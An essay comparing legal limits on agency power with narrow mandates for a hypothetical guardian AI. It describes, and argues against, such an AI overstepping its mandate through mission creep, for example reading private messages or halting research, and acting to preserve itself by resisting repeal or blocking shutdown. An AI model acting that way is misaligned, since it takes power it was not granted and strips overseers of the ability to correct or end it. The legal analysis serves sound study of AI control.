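# Legal limits on agency power as a model for narrow AI mandates

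## Narrow mandates for agencies and for AI systems

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do. Legislatures create agencies for stated purposes, such as keeping medicines safe or air clean, and give them powers to pursue those purposes. Courts hear complaints that an agency has gone further than its legislature allowed. American judges apply four main doctrines in these cases. In ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers") review, courts compare an agency's act with the powers it holds. The nondelegation doctrine limits the powers Congress may give agencies, and the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization for very large powers. The rules on deference determine how far a court accepts an agency's own reading of the law.

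In the last few years, legal scholars and AI researchers have taken an interest in legal limits on agency power because someone may one day give a very capable AI system a narrow and important job, such as preventing a man-made pandemic, along with real power to do it. Whoever does so will want the system to stick to the job. Legislatures have long had much the same problem with agencies, and the record of what worked and what failed is public.

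For both agencies and AI systems, the delegator is the body that hands over power, and the delegate is the body or system that receives it. The delegate's mandate is the text that sets its purpose and powers. An agency's mandate is its enabling statute.

### Why delegators hand over power, and why they limit it

Legislators usually delegate because they lack expertise. People want clean drinking water and safe prescription drugs, but, as *Delegation to Nonexperts* points out, nobody expects legislators to spend years studying water chemistry and pharmacology before they pass a law. They give the job to an agency that already employs experts in those fields.

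Ball and Gao (2023) summarize economists' standard model of this arrangement, which goes back to work by Bengt Holmström in 1977. A principal (the delegator) hands decisions to an agent who has better information but biased preferences. If the agent has no discretion, that information goes unused. More discretion lets the agent use more of it but also lets the bias affect decisions more. Often the principal does best by setting a range of decisions and letting the agent choose freely within it. A limited mandate sets such a range in legal form.

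Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that agencies know more about their fields than the legislature that created them or the courts that review them, and that they sometimes drift from their public purpose through internal pressures or capture by the industries they regulate. A capable AI system likewise has better information than the people overseeing it and may have different aims. Caputo concludes that delegation to AI, like delegation to agencies, should be for specific and limited purposes, and that people might keep some matters largely in their own hands, such as the military use of autonomous AI. Caputo has modest jobs in mind for AI. For example, an AI could propose the threshold at which a company must test a new model for danger, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal.

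Congress may delegate to agencies for more than their expertise, since it could hire more experts of its own, as the legal scholar Stiglitz points out in The Regulatory Review's *Voters’ Distrust of Legislators Drives Agency Lawmaking*. Stiglitz argues in *Delegating for Trust* that agencies must follow procedures that make their decisions transparent and credibly rational, and that Congress may delegate to get the benefit of those procedures. If that is right, the constraints on an agency are part of the reason to delegate to it. A delegator who chose an AI system for its competence alone would overlook the value of such constraints.

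Private law also distinguishes between what a delegate can do and what it may do. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the fiduciary law scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that a person who holds power for someone else could always use it for more purposes than the grant allows. The law of agency, which concerns anyone who acts on another's behalf and not government agencies in particular, has a developed method for deciding what an agent may do. Because written instructions never cover everything, an agent also has implied authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to have granted. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent with something urgent to send and no direction about how to send it, who probably has implied authority to pay for FedEx. An agent has no authority for an act if nobody in that position could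 reasonably have believed that the grant covered it.

Public law calls the same idea implied power, meaning a power that the mandate does not state but that comes with a stated power or purpose. Every workable mandate needs some implied powers, and this need causes much of the trouble with narrow mandates.

### Guardian AI proposals

A guardian AI is a very capable AI system that holds power only to prevent specified catastrophes. The AI researcher Goertzel described an early, detailed version of something close to this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that technology was putting ever more destructive power within reach of small groups, that halting its advance was not feasible, and that a temporary caretaker would be much easier to build than an AI fit to transform the world for good. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance,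 and control a large force of robots. It would choose the actions it calculated would best serve its preprogrammed goals, and it would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Several of those goals restrain the Nanny. It would have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance. Other goals are very broad, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Under another, the Nanny would stop anyone from developing technology that could interfere with its other goals. The limits of that goal are hard to identify. It would seem to cover, for example, encryption that defeats the Nanny's surveillance.

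Goertzel anticipated the worry that the Nanny would misread its goals, so he gave it the further goal of staying open to human suggestions that it was doing so, though he conceded that it might misread that goal too. He answered the worry that it would become a dictator by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. This is a fair answer to the fear of a selfish delegate, but it doesn't address the fear of a dutiful one that extends its reach for the sake of the mission. According to *Nanny AI*, a short summary of the debate, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a nanny would be easier to build than a fully benevolent AI, suggesting that making one safe would require solving most of the same problems.

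*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a later and deliberately narrower proposal for an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The system would keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to national authorities. But it would also block or audit the training of rival superintelligences, and improve itself so that other AI could safely advance behind it. It would stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, guard against permanent AI-enforced authoritarianism, and prevent extortion in international negotiations.

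Mission creep is the growth of a delegate's activity beyond its original purpose. Something like it happens in the night-watchman proposal before any machine exists. A human drafter starts with keeping the peace and, through steps that each look sensible, extends the mandate to policing negotiation tactics. The proposal does at least treat the limits of the mandate as a legal problem. It compares resolving ambiguities to the way courts interpret statutes, and suggests that a panel of humans, AIs or both resolve them.

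### The argument that the mission must creep

The standard worry about guardian AI is that it would expand its own mandate, however carefully the drafters had limited it.

1. The system's goal is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible.
2. Almost everything people do changes the chance of catastrophe a little. Schools train future biologists, elections change research budgets, and private conversations spread ideas.
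3. A system that always picks the act with the lowest resulting chance of catastrophe therefore has a reason to interfere in any of these, whenever interference would help even slightly.
4. The chance never reaches zero, so the reasons never run out.
5. The system's own survival, resources and freedom to act also affect the chance, so it has a reason to protect and enlarge them.

A little notation shows where the pressure comes from. Let the system score an outcome 1 if no catastrophe happens and 0 if one does. The expected score of an act $a$ is then

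$$E[U \mid a] = P(\text{no catastrophe} \mid a),$$

and the system picks the act that makes this number largest. Suppose that closing a field of biology would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.09%. The medicines that the field would have produced appear nowhere in the score, so the system closes the field.

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the act with the highest probability-weighted value, measured on one consistent scale. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, gives a well-known example of an enchanted broom whose task is to fill one cauldron. The task sounds tightly bounded, but if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability,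 so it keeps fetching water. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the same point with an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always run another test to check the count. An agent that cares only about one small region of space could still gather resources from far outside it to defend it better.

So a small goal does not by itself produce a small range of activity. But Bostrom attaches a condition that people who repeat the argument tend to drop. The agent keeps going only as long as no other act has a higher expected value and the extra effort has no relevant downside. If the score also counted lost medicines, closing the field of biology might lower it. But designers would then have to list everything that matters and weigh it correctly, and the broom's trouble began with a list that was too short. People also dispute whether the argument needs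 an expected-utility maximizer at all.

### The reply from legal reasoning

Lawyers do not usually reason from effects to powers. Road speeds affect how many Americans die each year, and so do rents, but no lawyer at the Food and Drug Administration concludes that the agency may set speed limits or cap rents. The lawyer asks whether the agency has the power before asking whether the act would do any good. In the notation above, the system would choose the best act from a set $M$ of acts that its mandate authorizes:

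$$\max_{a \in M} P(\text{no catastrophe} \mid a).$$

An act outside $M$ is excluded before anyone compares benefits, so steps 1 and 2 of the mission-creep argument can be true while step 3 fails.

The reply is that an AI trained to follow rules as lawyers do might reason in this second way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) gives some reason to think the comparison is more than a metaphor. A judge extends the patterns in past cases to a new one, and a language model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When several extensions fit equally well, the judge chooses among them by principle or policy, and developers likewise train models to choose by values such as fairness. But the similarity also counts against the reply. When the precedents run out and a judge turns to values, one of those available is preventing harm, which can favor a broad reading of a power.

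The set $M$ of authorized actions has to be worked out, because it includes implied powers. These depend partly on what the stated job requires, so deciding whether an action is authorized can require considering its effects. An AI that treated every useful action as authorized would not be narrow.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of legal alignment, which uses legal rules, methods of reasoning and institutional structures to shape how AI systems behave. The paper describes three routes.

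Law can supply the content of the rules. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that respects copyright when it builds a website, whether or not copyright law formally binds an AI. For a guardian AI, laws on the privacy of communications could rule out some kinds of snooping from the start. Kolt and colleagues regard such compliance as a minimum for good behavior. For guardians that minimum may be quite low, because legislators wrote existing law for people and organizations and have seldom needed to forbid a single actor from shutting down a whole branch of science.

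Law can also guide how a system reasons when its instructions are vague. Suppose an AI's standing instructions include "respect privacy", and a user asks it to unmask anonymous social media accounts from public information. A legally aligned system would compare similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. Most of the mission-creep dispute concerns this kind of reasoning, specifically how a delegate interprets the limits of its own mandate.

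The remaining route uses legal concepts and institutions as blueprints for structuring AI systems. An AI assistant that handles someone's money could follow the principles of agency law by acting within a defined scope, avoiding conflicts of interest and checking with the user when the scope is unclear. Administrative law offers another blueprint, in which one body writes the mandate, another acts under it and a court settles disputes about its meaning.

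Lawyers disagree about how to interpret laws, and an AI that learned from them would inherit the disagreement. Textualists read a law by the ordinary meaning of its words and set aside the legislature's intentions, while purposivists read it by the aim the legislature had in passing it. Textualism often keeps mandates narrow, but broad words in their ordinary meaning give broad powers. If a law says a food safety agency may "inspect any premises", a strict textualist might let it inspect a bookshop, and a purposivist would not.

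### A sample mandate

The following mandate is the author's own illustration. No government or company has proposed it.

> Prevent the release of engineered pathogens able to kill more than a million people. For this purpose the system may screen orders for synthetic DNA and block dangerous ones.

The background is that companies manufacture DNA to order and ship it to laboratories, and a malicious customer could try to buy the genetic material of a dangerous organism this way. Four acts test how far the mandate reaches:

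- (a) blocking an order for synthetic DNA;
- (b) reading laboratory workers' private messages;
- (c) halting all AI research that could help design pathogens;
- (d) resisting repeal of the mandate.

A system designed only to lower the risk could argue for every one of them. To determine its authority, a system would have to work out how the two sentences fit together. If the first sentence grants power, screening and blocking are just examples of what the system may do, and (b) and (c) become arguable. If the first sentence only states an aim, the system has only the powers listed in the second sentence and whatever those powers necessarily imply. The words "for this purpose" favor the second reading but do not quite settle the question.

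Act (a) is within the mandate on either reading, so long as the order is dangerous. "Dangerous" itself needs interpreting, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a sequence that would look alarming from an unknown buyer. The power to screen orders seems to fairly imply the power to check who the buyer is. Act (b) goes much further. A purposivist could defend it on the ground that private messages might well reveal what a strange order is for, but another purposivist could answer that the drafters deliberately chose a less intrusive tool. Act (c) has the weakest connection to DNA orders and by far the largest consequences, since the same research may also produce treatments.

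Act (d) concerns the mandate's own continued existence. A maximizer clearly has a reason to protect it. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, and MIRI draws a similar conclusion about being switched off. The law is just as clear that an agency can't resist the end of its mandate. Its officials may argue against the repeal of their statute, but once the legislature has repealed it, they have no powers to resist with. A drafter could complicate this by writing some protection into the text, as the night-watchman proposal does when it has the system block any shutdown outside a procedure agreed in advance. The sample mandate contains no such clause, and neither of its sentences can plausibly be read to cover (d), even if resistance might greatly lower the risk of a pandemic.

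## Ultra vires review: comparing an act with the grant of power

An agency can't resist its own repeal because nobody gave it the power to do so. In ultra vires review, courts apply the same reasoning to acts that are less obviously outside an agency's powers. They compare the act with the grant of power in five steps.

1. Identify the act: what exactly did the delegate do, or what does it propose to do?
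2. Find the power claimed for it. The delegate must point to something in its mandate, since it has no general power to do good.
3. Read that power's terms, including any purpose, condition or procedure that comes with it.
4. Ask whether the act falls within those terms or, failing that, is incidental to something that does.
5. If it is neither, treat the act as void, meaning that it has no legal effect.

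Unlike a private person, who may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, a delegate may do only what someone has authorized. If the mandate doesn't mention an act, that counts against the delegate's power to do it.

These steps spell out the set $M$ of authorized acts on which the legal reply to the mission-creep argument depends. If $G$ is the list of powers in the mandate and $X$ is whatever the mandate forbids, then

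$$M = \{\,a : a \text{ is within, or incidental to, some power } g \in G\,\} \setminus X.$$

The probability of a catastrophe appears nowhere in this definition, though a loose reading of "incidental" can bring it back in.

### Company objects clauses

Judges developed much of this doctrine in cases about companies. Shah (2026), in *The Right Standard for Ultra Vires Claims*, notes that some of the earliest ultra vires claims accused corporations of exceeding their charters. The English Companies Act of 1862 required a company's founders to file a memorandum stating its objects, meaning the kinds of business it existed to do. The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company were mainly to make and sell railway carriages and equipment, and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors acquired a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor,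 Riche, to build the line. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

In *Ashbury v Riche* (1875) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the contract void because a company that makes railway carriages has no power to build the railway. Riche relied on the words "general contractors", which in ordinary speech might well cover building work. Lord Cairns interpreted the phrase by reference to the words "mechanical engineers" next to it, because otherwise it would let the company make contracts of every kind, even for insurance. The Lords also held that the shareholders could not have saved the contract by approving it unanimously, because the limits in the memorandum also protected creditors and later shareholders, who had no say in such a vote. Similarly, if the overseers of an AI system approved an act outside its mandate, their approval would not widen the mandate unless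 they also had the power to amend it.

If courts let companies do only what their memoranda expressly mention, business would be impossible, since few memoranda mention even buying stationery. In *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), the House of Lords allowed a railway company's agreement to supply rolling stock to another, although the company's Acts of Parliament did not expressly provide for it. Lord Selborne accepted the *Ashbury* doctrine but wanted judges to apply it reasonably. They should not hold an act ultra vires if they could fairly regard it as incidental to what Parliament had authorized, or as a consequence of it, unless Parliament had expressly prohibited it.

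Company lawyers then avoided the limit by writing memoranda with long lists of objects, covering every business a client might enter. Judges responded by looking for the company's main object and treating the rest as means of pursuing it. So the lawyers added a clause making every item an independent object. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a rubber company with this kind of memorandum had underwritten shares in an oil company. The House of Lords plainly disliked the drafting but gave effect to it.

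*Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) went further. A housing developer's memorandum let it carry on any other business that its directors thought it could advantageously combine with its existing ones. The company claimed a fee for introducing another firm to a source of finance, and the Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring this work within the company's powers. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are now unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, and even a restriction doesn't generally invalidate a contract.

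This happened without anyone misreading anything, because the drafters worked for the companies, and the people who dealt with those companies didn't want void contracts either. Whoever drafts a mandate for a guardian AI would be similarly tempted to broaden it, because each time the system stood by during a real threat, the limit would look like a drafting mistake. A clause like the one in *Bell Houses* would be an easy fix, but it would let the delegate decide the fourth step for itself.

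### Purpose, error and incidental powers in English public law

Public authorities can't rewrite their own statutes, so the doctrine kept its force against them, and English judges extended it.

An act can match the words of a power and still be ultra vires if the delegate used the power for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the prices that the Milk Marketing Board paid them. The minister had the power to send such complaints to a committee of investigation, and he refused. One of the reasons his department gave was that, if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect him to act on its report. The statute seemed to leave the choice entirely to him. But the House of Lords held that Parliament had given him the discretion in order to promote the policy and objects of the Act, and that he could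 not use it to frustrate them. He had to consider the complaint again on proper grounds. (The committee did then investigate and sided with the farmers, and the government declined to follow its report.)

In *Padfield*, the purpose of the Act narrowed a power that Parliament had granted, but it could not have created a new one. The minister could not have seized the Board's bank accounts, even if this would have helped dairy farmers. Similarly, the International Court of Justice refused in 1996 to infer from the World Health Organization's health mission a power to ask whether nuclear weapons are lawful. An AI that had learned to use purpose in this way would treat "prevent the release of engineered pathogens" as a reason not to misuse its screening power, but not as a source of further powers.

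*Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969) concerned a delegate that misunderstood its mandate. Egypt had seized a British mining company's property in 1956 and later paid Britain a sum to compensate owners. The Commission, which distributed the money, read its rules to require that any successor to the owner also be British, and it rejected the company's claim because an Egyptian organization had since acquired the property. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that a successor's nationality was irrelevant when the original owner was the one claiming. The Commission had therefore rejected the claim on a ground it had no power to consider, and its decision was a nullity. Parliament had provided that no court could question the Commission's determinations, but the majority held that this protected only valid ones. Later English judges took *Anisminic* to mean that almost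 any error of law that affects a decision puts it outside the delegate's powers, even if the misreading was honest or reasonable.

The leading case on incidental powers involved Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council that speculated on interest rates through swaps. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, with one usually paying a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. By 1989 the council had entered nearly 600 swaps and related deals on notional sums of about £6 billion, though its debts were around £390 million. No statute mentioned swaps, so the council relied on a general provision that let local authorities do anything that would facilitate, or was conducive or incidental to, their functions.

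That clause is very broad, and the judges disagreed about how far it went. The Court of Appeal thought that a council could sometimes use swaps to manage the interest on its real debts, but not trade them for profit. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991) the House of Lords held that councils could not use swaps at all. Parliament had set out in detail how councils could borrow, and the Lords would not use a general clause to add to a scheme that looked complete. Lord Templeman said that a power is not incidental merely because it would be convenient, desirable or profitable. The swaps were void, even those with banks that had acted in good faith.

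*McCarthy & Stone*, decided the same year, sets a limit that seems especially useful for AI mandates. Richmond council charged property developers £25 for a meeting to discuss a planning application before they submitted it. The Lords accepted that giving such advice was incidental to the council's job of deciding applications, but held that charging for it was only incidental to the incidental, and so beyond the council's powers. Without a rule like this, a delegate could move far from its mandate in small steps, each helpful to the one before.

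### The American cases

American law begins with much the same test. The American School of Magnetic Healing was a Missouri business that taught that the mind could cure many of the body's ills. Around 1900 the postmaster general decided it was a fraud and stopped delivering its mail. As Shah recounts, in *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902) the Supreme Court asked simply whether the statutes that let him withhold mail from frauds justified what he did. It found that they did not cover a business built on a contested opinion about healing, and told the lower courts to order him to temporarily stop withholding the school's mail.

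No statute had given the School a right to sue. Congress has since passed several that let people challenge agencies in court, above all the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* explains why suits like the School's are still useful. For example, the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so people challenging the president's own acts often have to sue in this older way.

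In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), a union challenged the National Labor Relations Board's decision to put professional and nonprofessional employees into one bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it. The labor statute required the vote, and the government did not deny that the Board had broken the law. It argued that Congress had allowed courts to review only the Board's final orders, and that this decision was not a final order. The Supreme Court still let the suit go ahead, because the Board had tried to use a power that Congress had specifically withheld.

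That opening turned out to be very narrow. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas, away from any reactor. The State of Texas and Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, argued that the Commission had no power to license private storage of this kind. But under the Hobbs Act, a review statute, only a "party" to the licensing proceeding could sue. Texas had never asked to become a party, and the Commission had rejected Fasken's request. Texas and Fasken argued that they could sue anyway because the license was ultra vires. A federal appeals court agreed and threw out the license.

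In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), six Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that without strict limits, ultra vires review would become an easy way around the Hobbs Act and similar statutes. A challenger must show that the agency went wholly beyond the powers Congress gave it and did something that a statute specifically forbids. Even then, the claim fails if Congress has provided another adequate route to court, or has ruled out every route except the one in the statute. Quoting his own earlier opinion, Kavanaugh called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. Texas and Fasken's claim failed because it was only an ordinary argument about the extent of the licensing power, and because they had had another route to court.

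The majority left the license in place without deciding whether the Commission had the power to grant it. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that the Commission clearly lacked that power because Congress had allowed private storage only at reactor sites.

### Does the strict standard govern every claim?

Government lawyers soon quoted Kavanaugh's words in cases where Congress had not obviously limited review. Whether they were right mattered a great deal, because about a fifth of the 577 lawsuits filed against the second Trump administration in its first year included an ultra vires claim, according to Shah.

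Shah, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of the District of Columbia who worked on a brief about this question in *Trump v. Cook*, argues that the strict standard is an exception for cases where Congress has confined review to a particular route and the plaintiff is trying to go around it. Otherwise courts ask the *McAnnulty* question, whether any law authorized the act. Shah cites, for example, *Harmon v. Brucker*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same year as *Leedom*. The secretary of the army had given soldiers less than honorable discharges because of things they did before they joined. The justices asked whether he had exceeded his powers, and did not look for a specific prohibition. The Court took a similar approach in 1981 to President Reagan's orders on Iranian assets. Kavanaugh's reason for being strict was also that people would otherwise evade review statutes,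 and that concern doesn't arise when there is no such statute.

The government argued that Congress did limit review of the president by confining the APA to agencies, so anyone who sues over a presidential act is going around a statute. Shah replies that nothing in the APA makes it the only way to get into court. A D.C. Circuit (2025) order gave the government some support by reciting the strict standard in a case against the president, though it tied that standard to cases where other review statutes are present. Lipshutz, in *Bypassing Agency Adjudication*, finds that plaintiffs who went to court before an agency had finished with them traditionally had to show that the act was clearly unlawful and that the remedy within the agency was inadequate. That is more than *McAnnulty* seems to require, but less than a specific prohibition.

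Observers disagreed about how much *NRC v. Texas* had changed. In *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025), at least two legal experts thought it might limit ultra vires review more widely. Lawfare took the opposite view, because Kavanaugh's formula was decades old and courts had long been more generous in cases about presidential acts. Shah's account fits the older cases better, because *Harmon* would be hard to explain if the strict standard had always governed every claim.

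The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the matter when President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". The government argued that Cook needed to meet the strict standard. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave her in office while the case continued. Chief Justice Roberts did not mention the strict standard in the majority opinion. He asked what "for cause" meant when Congress used it in 1913, and found that officers with a fixed term and this kind of protection had a right to notice of the charges and some opportunity to respond. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet that requirement, so the attempted removal was void, although the president could try again using the proper procedure.

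The statute did not mention notice or a hearing. The majority found the requirement in two earlier Supreme Court decisions, which it saw as the background to the statute. Under the strict standard, Cook would probably have lost, because an implied requirement is hardly a specific prohibition. The case also shows that the third step can involve as much inference as the fourth, since a power can come with unwritten conditions.

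Justice Thomas, in dissent, listed the requirements from *NRC v. Texas* and objected that the majority had waived them for Cook. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Trump v. Cook* (2025), a case page updated after the decision, treats his objection as confirmation that the majority applied the ordinary standard. That description is fair, but Roberts never explained why the ordinary standard was the right one. He wrote only, in a footnote, that plaintiffs can often sue "in equity" (ask a court to stop an official's unlawful act) without a right to sue created by Congress. A lower court that preferred the strict standard could still confine *Cook* to the Federal Reserve, since much of the opinion is about that institution's unusual history.

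A dispute over a White House ballroom raised the issue again within weeks. The National Trust for Historic Preservation had sued to stop the president from replacing the East Wing with a privately funded ballroom. Its first attempt failed in district court in February, partly because the Trust had not brought an ultra vires claim (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). By the end of March the same court had granted the Trust an injunction. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary (2026), the district court reasoned that Congress controls federal property and that no statute authorized the president to demolish a wing of the White House and put a ballroom there. The government appealed and argued for the strict standard, according to Shah and Michelman's *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union of the District of Columbia* (2026).

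On August 7 the appeals court ruled for the Trust. Millett and Garcia (2026), the two judges in the majority, reasoned from the premise that Congress has complete control over the White House and its grounds. They called the ballroom "not a matter for Executive self-help", as quoted in Roll Call's *White House ballroom must be approved by Congress, court rules* (2026). Judge Rao dissented, partly because she thought the Trust had no right to bring this suit, according to JURIST's *Appeals court blocks White House ballroom, says only Congress can authorize it* (2026). The majority paused its ruling so that the government could go to the Supreme Court.

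The result does little to settle the dispute over the standard, because the Trust might have won on either one. A federal statute forbids putting up a building on federal parks or public grounds in Washington without express authority from Congress, which is very like a specific prohibition.

### Acts (a) and (b) under the sample mandate

Act (a), blocking an order for synthetic DNA, passes easily because the grant expressly includes this power. The order must be dangerous, and the system must block it to prevent the release of a pathogen able to kill more than a million people. The second condition excludes some dangerous orders. An order for the genes of a toxin that could kill a dozen people is dangerous in the ordinary sense, but blocking it would do nothing to prevent the release of such a pathogen.

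The system could still go wrong with (a) in the ways *Anisminic* and *Padfield* illustrate. Suppose it took "dangerous" to mean "unlike anything this customer has ordered before" and blocked a vaccine laboratory's order for that reason. It would have answered the wrong question, and an English court would hold the block void. Or suppose it refused all orders from a university until the university handed over its staff's emails. Each refusal might look like a use of the blocking power, but the system would be using that power to get something the mandate doesn't entitle it to.

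Act (b) is reading laboratory workers' private messages. At the first step, the system has to describe the act honestly, as "reading a biologist's messages to her sister" rather than "investigating an order", which sounds like screening. No stated power covers the act, because a customer's messages are not part of an order. Whether it is within the system's power then depends on what "incidental" means. The table applies four possible meanings to (b) and to the more modest act of checking the buyer's identity.

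| What counts as incidental | Checking who the buyer is | Reading laboratory workers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever serves the mandate's purpose | Allowed | Allowed |
| Whatever makes a stated power easier to use | Allowed | Allowed if the messages would help in judging an order |
| Only what a stated power needs in order to work | Probably allowed | Not allowed, unless screening fails without it |
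| The same, but nothing that merely supports another incidental act | Probably allowed | Not allowed as a way of checking the buyer |

A system that adopted the first meaning would be repeating the mission-creep argument, whatever legal vocabulary it used. The second meaning is close to the wording of the council's statute in *Hazell*, which the Lords refused to read as broadly as possible. The third and fourth keep the mandate narrow. Lord Selborne's test of what a court may "fairly" regard as incidental doesn't specify which meaning applies, so an AI that had learned only his formula could defend any of the last three.

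Judges would have a further reason to reject (b). In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), agents of a British minister broke into a writer's house and took his papers, looking for seditious material. Lord Camden found no law that authorized the search, and he would not accept state necessity as a substitute. Since then judges have generally required clear authority before they let officials go through private papers, and "screen orders" is not clear authority to read anyone's mail. An AI system that followed this tradition would reject (b) even if it interpreted incidental powers broadly elsewhere. It would also recognize that necessity is the argument it would be most likely to use to justify exceeding its mandate.

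The American strict standard could produce a very different result. The sample mandate contains no prohibitions, so if its drafters had also restricted who could go to court, as Congress did in the Hobbs Act, a laboratory worker who sued over (b) would have no specific prohibition to cite and would probably lose. That loss would not mean that the mandate authorized (b), because the strict standard determines only when a court will step in. A delegate trying to stay within its powers still has to go through the five steps. Court reports contain many cases in which the challenger lost and the act stood, and an AI that took each one as an example of a lawful act would learn too wide a view of agency power.

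The drafters could add a sentence forbidding the system to read private communications, which would give a challenger the prohibition that the strict standard requires. But lawyers often infer that whatever is missing from a list of prohibitions is allowed, so the drafters would also have to state that the prohibition does not enlarge any power granted elsewhere in the mandate.

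## The nondelegation doctrine: what may be handed over at all

A drafter who wanted to avoid arguments about what is "incidental" could write a mandate that says only "do whatever makes a pandemic less likely". A court could then hardly ever find the delegate's acts ultra vires, because the set $M$ of authorized acts would contain almost anything that might help. Under the nondelegation doctrine, American courts review the grant of power itself, rather than the acts done under it, and ask whether Congress gave the delegate enough guidance. If Congress did not, the grant is void and even sensible acts under it have no legal basis.

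Article I of the Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress. It doesn't expressly forbid Congress to delegate that power, so *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, a Cato Institute essay, finds the source of the doctrine in the Constitution's structure. The philosopher John Locke had argued that the people gave legislators the power to make laws, not to make other legislators. English courts have no equivalent doctrine because Parliament may delegate as much as it likes, so they can only read a broad grant narrowly.

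### The intelligible principle

The American test comes from a tariff dispute. Congress had set the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, at four cents a pound, but it let the president raise or lower duties by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised the duty to six cents, and an importer objected that only Congress could set customs duties. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice Taft held that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the delegate must follow. The importer's case was weak because Congress had chosen both the formula and the range.

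Only two statutory provisions have failed this test in the Supreme Court, both in 1935 and both from the National Industrial Recovery Act, part of President Roosevelt's response to the Depression. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. *The Underestimated History of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Gray, 2022) recounts that in *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court found nothing in the Act that limited or controlled this authority. The power was small, covering one product and one kind of ban, but Congress had not said when the president should use it. Justice Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the Act's general aims were enough guidance for such a confined power.

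The other provision was far broader. Trade associations could write "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and the president could make them law by approving them. The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of violating the Live Poultry Code. Open Casebook's *Delegation & Nondelegation* reproduces some of the conditions for approval, including that an association place no inequitable restrictions on membership. Such conditions restricted who could write a code much more than what it could contain. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, all nine justices, including Cardozo, found the delegation unconstitutional.

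Since then the Court has upheld instructions to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates for natural gas. It reads such phrases together with the rest of the statute, which usually makes them more definite than they look. Even so, a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

### The failed revival

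For a few years the doctrine seemed about to become much stricter. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general decide how it applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), but only four justices stood by the intelligible principle test, as The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* notes. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, wanted Congress to make the policy choices itself and let others fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule Congress had already made. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but said he was willing to reconsider the test, and Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, later showed interest too. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in *Federal Administrative Law*, count five likely votes for a stricter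 rule at that point, and perhaps a sixth.

Those votes weren't there when the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund, and the FCC recalculates the percentage every quarter. Congress set no rate or cap and required only that the contributions be "sufficient" to support the programs.

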